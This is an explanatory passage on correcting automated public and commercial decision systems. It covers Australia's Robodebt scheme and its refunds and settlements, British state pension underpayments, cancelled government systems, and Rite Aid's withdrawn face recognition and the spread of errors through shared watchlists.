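Lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for welfare policy, warned in late 2014 that averaging might not be consistent with the law. The scheme began in July 2015 anyway, and it raised debts from averaging alone until November 2019.

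The government had several chances to stop the scheme earlier. The Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which heard appeals against welfare decisions, rejected averaging in numerous cases, but the government continued to use it. An appeal could therefore cancel one person's debt while leaving the method in place for everyone else. By early 2017 the press was also covering the problem. In *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*, Federal Court judge Beach (2026) recalls that a royal commission concluded the government should have abandoned or drastically revised the scheme at that point.

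Instead, the department paused the scheme to improve it. The scheme resumed after the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about the government, decided in April 2017 that it was operating lawfully. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) has since found that a senior official intentionally misled the Ombudsman during that investigation, and that another had misled colleagues in 2015 while they were preparing the proposal for ministers. The commission cleared four other people of corrupt conduct. It did not refer the two officials to prosecutors because too little of the evidence was admissible in a criminal court.

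This strongly supports the critics' claim that organisations defend past decisions, but it is weaker evidence that software makes them do so. Ministers had counted on large savings, and officials might have defended a paper scheme that promised the same savings just as hard. Automation made the delay more damaging, because the scheme wrongly asserted debts against about 433,000 people, an average of more than 8,000 for each month it ran.

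The halt to debt recovery was incomplete. In *Services Australia's Income Compliance Program* (Manthorpe, 2021), a later Ombudsman criticised the agency for not freezing all recovery at once while it worked out which debts were unlawful. Sadler reports in *ServicesAus' tech systems made robodebt worse* that inadequate computer systems were part of the reason. People who had set up their own regular payments could also keep paying unless someone told them they could stop.

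### Finding and refunding the debts

Correcting software depends on good records, as Mullainathan accepts. According to Manthorpe, Services Australia had not recorded on each person's file whether a debt relied on averaging, so staff had to identify the debts that did manually. A database field for this would have saved much of the work. The government did not promise refunds until May 2020, six months after the halt.

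Repayment then went fairly quickly. The government had recovered about A$751 million from 381,000 people, and by the time of a court settlement in June 2021 it had returned A$707.9 million, or 94%, according to the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021). It also agreed to withdraw the debts, which came to at least A$1.763 billion. The critics are too pessimistic here, because once the agency knew which debts were faulty, the government cancelled all of them with one decision, and nobody had to win an appeal.

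Some people who had already appealed were worse off, because the agency could not simply refund a debt if the tribunal had relied on averaging to uphold it. In April 2021 Manthorpe was still urging the agency to find a solution. A refund was not necessarily final, because the agency could raise a new debt for the same period from better evidence.

The 2021 settlement added A$112 million, including legal costs, to the refunds. After those costs, about 394,000 people received an average of roughly A$260 each, mainly as compensation for the time they had gone without their money. Another 202,000 members of the class action received nothing, either because the agency had calculated their debts from evidence such as payslips or because they had owed at least as much as they paid.

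### The second settlement

The judge who approved the 2021 settlement saw little evidence that ministers or officials had known the scheme was unlawful, and thought a blunder was more likely than a conspiracy. The royal commission then obtained more than 958,000 government documents and published thousands of them. The published documents allowed the claimants to allege misfeasance in public office. That claim requires that an official caused harm by acting unlawfully, and either knew the conduct was unlawful or was reckless about whether it was.

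In September 2025 the government agreed to pay a further A$475 million in compensation. In *Robodebt Class Action Appeal Settlement*, Attorney-General Rowland called this the largest class action settlement in Australian history. The Federal Court approved the settlement in June 2026. Legal and administrative costs could raise the total to A$548.5 million, including up to A$60 million for assessing claims and distributing the money.

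Most eligible people can choose a fixed payment of A$1,000 or A$1,750, or ask for an individual assessment. Individual payments can be much larger, including up to A$50,000 for a psychiatric illness, but claimants have to provide evidence. Relatives can claim if a debt contributed materially to someone's death and the death made them mentally ill. In October 2026, Services Australia expected fixed payments to continue until March 2027 and individual payments to start in mid-2028, almost nine years after the scheme stopped.

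The government paid the refunds without waiting for applications, but the new compensation goes only to people who registered. About 116,000 had registered by the time the court gave its approval, at most 27% of the 433,000 people with unlawful debts.

### What the scheme cost the government

Australia's prime minister read out the royal commission's estimate in July 2023, as the Department of Social Services' *Minister Shorten press conference at Parliament House, Canberra* records. Creating, running, suspending and winding back the scheme had cost A$971.4 million. It had saved A$406.2 million, so the net loss was

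A$971.4 million − A$406.2 million = A$565.2 million.

The second settlement could bring the loss to about A$1.1 billion. The government had expected the package of measures that included Robodebt to save A$1.7 billion over five years.

These totals cannot be read as the price of withdrawal, because they include the cost of building and operating the scheme. They also omit whatever the debts cost the people who received them. (The prime minister put their number at 526,000, compared with the court's 433,000.)

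The cost of replacing lost capacity is harder to find. Without income averaging, officials again need payslips, bank statements or information from employers before they can establish a debt. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) also recommended more social workers and more face-to-face help. Staff had reviewed only 20,000 files a year under the old methods, so going back to them would not replace the capacity the government thought it had bought, though much of that apparent capacity was for producing debts that did not exist.

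### Thirty-five years of pension errors

Britain's Department for Work and Pensions has had to repair a failure for which its staff were mainly responsible. Under the state pension rules for people who retired before April 2016, many married women, widows and people over 80 became entitled to more money when their circumstances changed, for example when a husband reached pension age. Staff were supposed to set a computer reminder and act on it when it came due. They often failed to do one or the other, according to a 2021 investigation by the National Audit Office, which scrutinises British public spending.

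The errors went back to 1985. Nobody at the department recognised the pattern until 2020, after a former pensions minister and journalists had taken up individual women's cases. In 2021 the department estimated that it had underpaid 134,000 pensioners by a little over £1 billion. A year later it raised the estimate to about 237,000 pensioners and nearly £1.5 billion.

Stopping the errors required better training and checks, since there was no system to switch off. Finding the victims took much more work. The department used computer scans to identify about 400,000 pensioners whose circumstances put them at risk, and staff then had to review the files because each case depended on a couple's own history. It expected the staff time to cost about £24 million by the end of 2023, or around £60 a file. Some pensioners died before their cases were corrected.

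| | Robodebt | British state pensions |
|---|---|---|
| How long the errors continued | Over 4 years | About 35 years |
| Source of the errors | One method applied to everyone | Separate lapses under complicated rules |
| People affected | About 433,000 | About 237,000 (2022 estimate) |
| How officials found them | Manual search for debts based on averaging | Computer scan, then a manual check of each file |
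| Main repair | A$751 million in refunds | Nearly £1.5 billion in arrears (2022 estimate) |

The two cases are poor evidence that human error lasts longer and automated error spreads faster. People noticed when Robodebt took their money, whereas a pensioner who had never received the right amount had little reason to complain. The costs aren't directly comparable, because Robodebt's include lawsuits over official misconduct, while the £24 million for the pension errors covers only staff time. Both cases also involved people and software. People chose Robodebt's method, and old computers that left so much to memory and manual reminders contributed to the pension errors.

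Before 2015, Services Australia's staff had also raised some debts by averaging. In 2021 Manthorpe recommended that the agency cancel any such debt if the person asked for a review. People with automated debts received refunds without asking, but people whose debts staff had raised would have to suspect a mistake from many years earlier and request a review. On this evidence, automation made the faulty decisions easier to correct as a group, even though poor records delayed the work.

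The same agency also made a different mistake when it divided wages between fortnights. Austaxpolicy's *Ombudsman releases second investigation report* dates this unlawful practice from about 2003 to December 2020. The agency noticed the problem in October 2020 and later paused requested reviews of older debts, according to the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Services Australia and the Department of Social Services*. The pause was sensible because the review method might be unlawful, but people who suspected an error had to wait for an answer.

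### Systems that governments have cancelled

Governments sometimes give up automated systems without a national scandal like Robodebt. In *Automating Public Services: Learning from Cancelled Systems* (2022), Joanna Redden and colleagues identified 61 systems that public bodies in Australia, New Zealand, Europe and North America had paused or cancelled, usually for several reasons. Agencies often doubted that a system worked, and many faced lawsuits, critical reporting or campaigns by civil society groups.

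Agencies can therefore withdraw a system, and sometimes their own doubts about its effectiveness are enough to make them do so. The study covers only cancellations, so it doesn't show how often agencies keep a system they ought to cancel. A cancellation also doesn't show that anyone repaired the earlier decisions. Michigan ended its automated fraud findings in 2015 but did not finish reviewing the old ones until 2017.

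### Taking face recognition out of a shop

Rite Aid, an American pharmacy chain, used face recognition from 2012 to 2020 to look for suspected shoplifters. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the company deployed the system mainly in non-white neighbourhoods, used poor-quality pictures and trained its staff badly. Staff confronted customers after false matches, and in one case searched an 11-year-old girl. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, alleged that one watchlist entry produced more than 900 alerts in five days, in over 130 stores across the country.

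The FTC's December 2023 order banned Rite Aid from using face recognition in its stores for five years. Stopping cost the company little because it had already switched the system off. The order also required Rite Aid to delete the images it had collected for the system and any models or algorithms derived from them, and to tell other companies that had received the images to do the same.

Deleting only the photographs would not have been enough, because the templates made from them can still produce matches. If a developer has also used the photographs to train a neural network, nobody can reliably isolate one person's contribution to it afterwards, so the developer may have to discard the network and train another without those photographs. A shop that bought finished software and never supplied training photographs only has to remove its photographs and templates.

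The order against Rite Aid did much less for customers whom staff had already stopped. It gave them no compensation, and the company would have struggled to find many of them. Deletion can also destroy the pictures that would prove a match false, so a shop that withdraws a system should first give customers a chance to request their records.

A shop can replace the work of a withdrawn system more easily than a benefits office can, provided it still has its guards. They can go back to watching for banned customers themselves, though they will probably recognise fewer of them. A store can also suspend its system for a while, as Sainsbury's did in East Dulwich, without finding or repairing any earlier decisions.

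Mistakes on a shared watchlist are also hard to repair because a wrong entry can lead to new bans that remain after it is deleted. Suppose that a shop wrongly lists a customer and 30 other shops receive the entry. Over six months, guards at four of them turn her away. One manager writes her name in the store's own book of banned customers, and a guard at another shop remembers her face. At a third shop she argues, and staff report her to the network for abusive behaviour, which adds a second entry. If the first shop then admits its mistake and deletes the original entry, the software may still recognise her from the second, and the other two bans do not depend on the software.

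To undo the mistake, the network would have to trace every alert the entry produced, tell each shop that the accusation was false, and ask it to cancel any action it took as a result. It could do this only if it had kept a record of the alerts. Facewatch normally deletes them within days, according to its privacy notice. After that, it might still know which shops had received the entry, but not which had turned the customer away.
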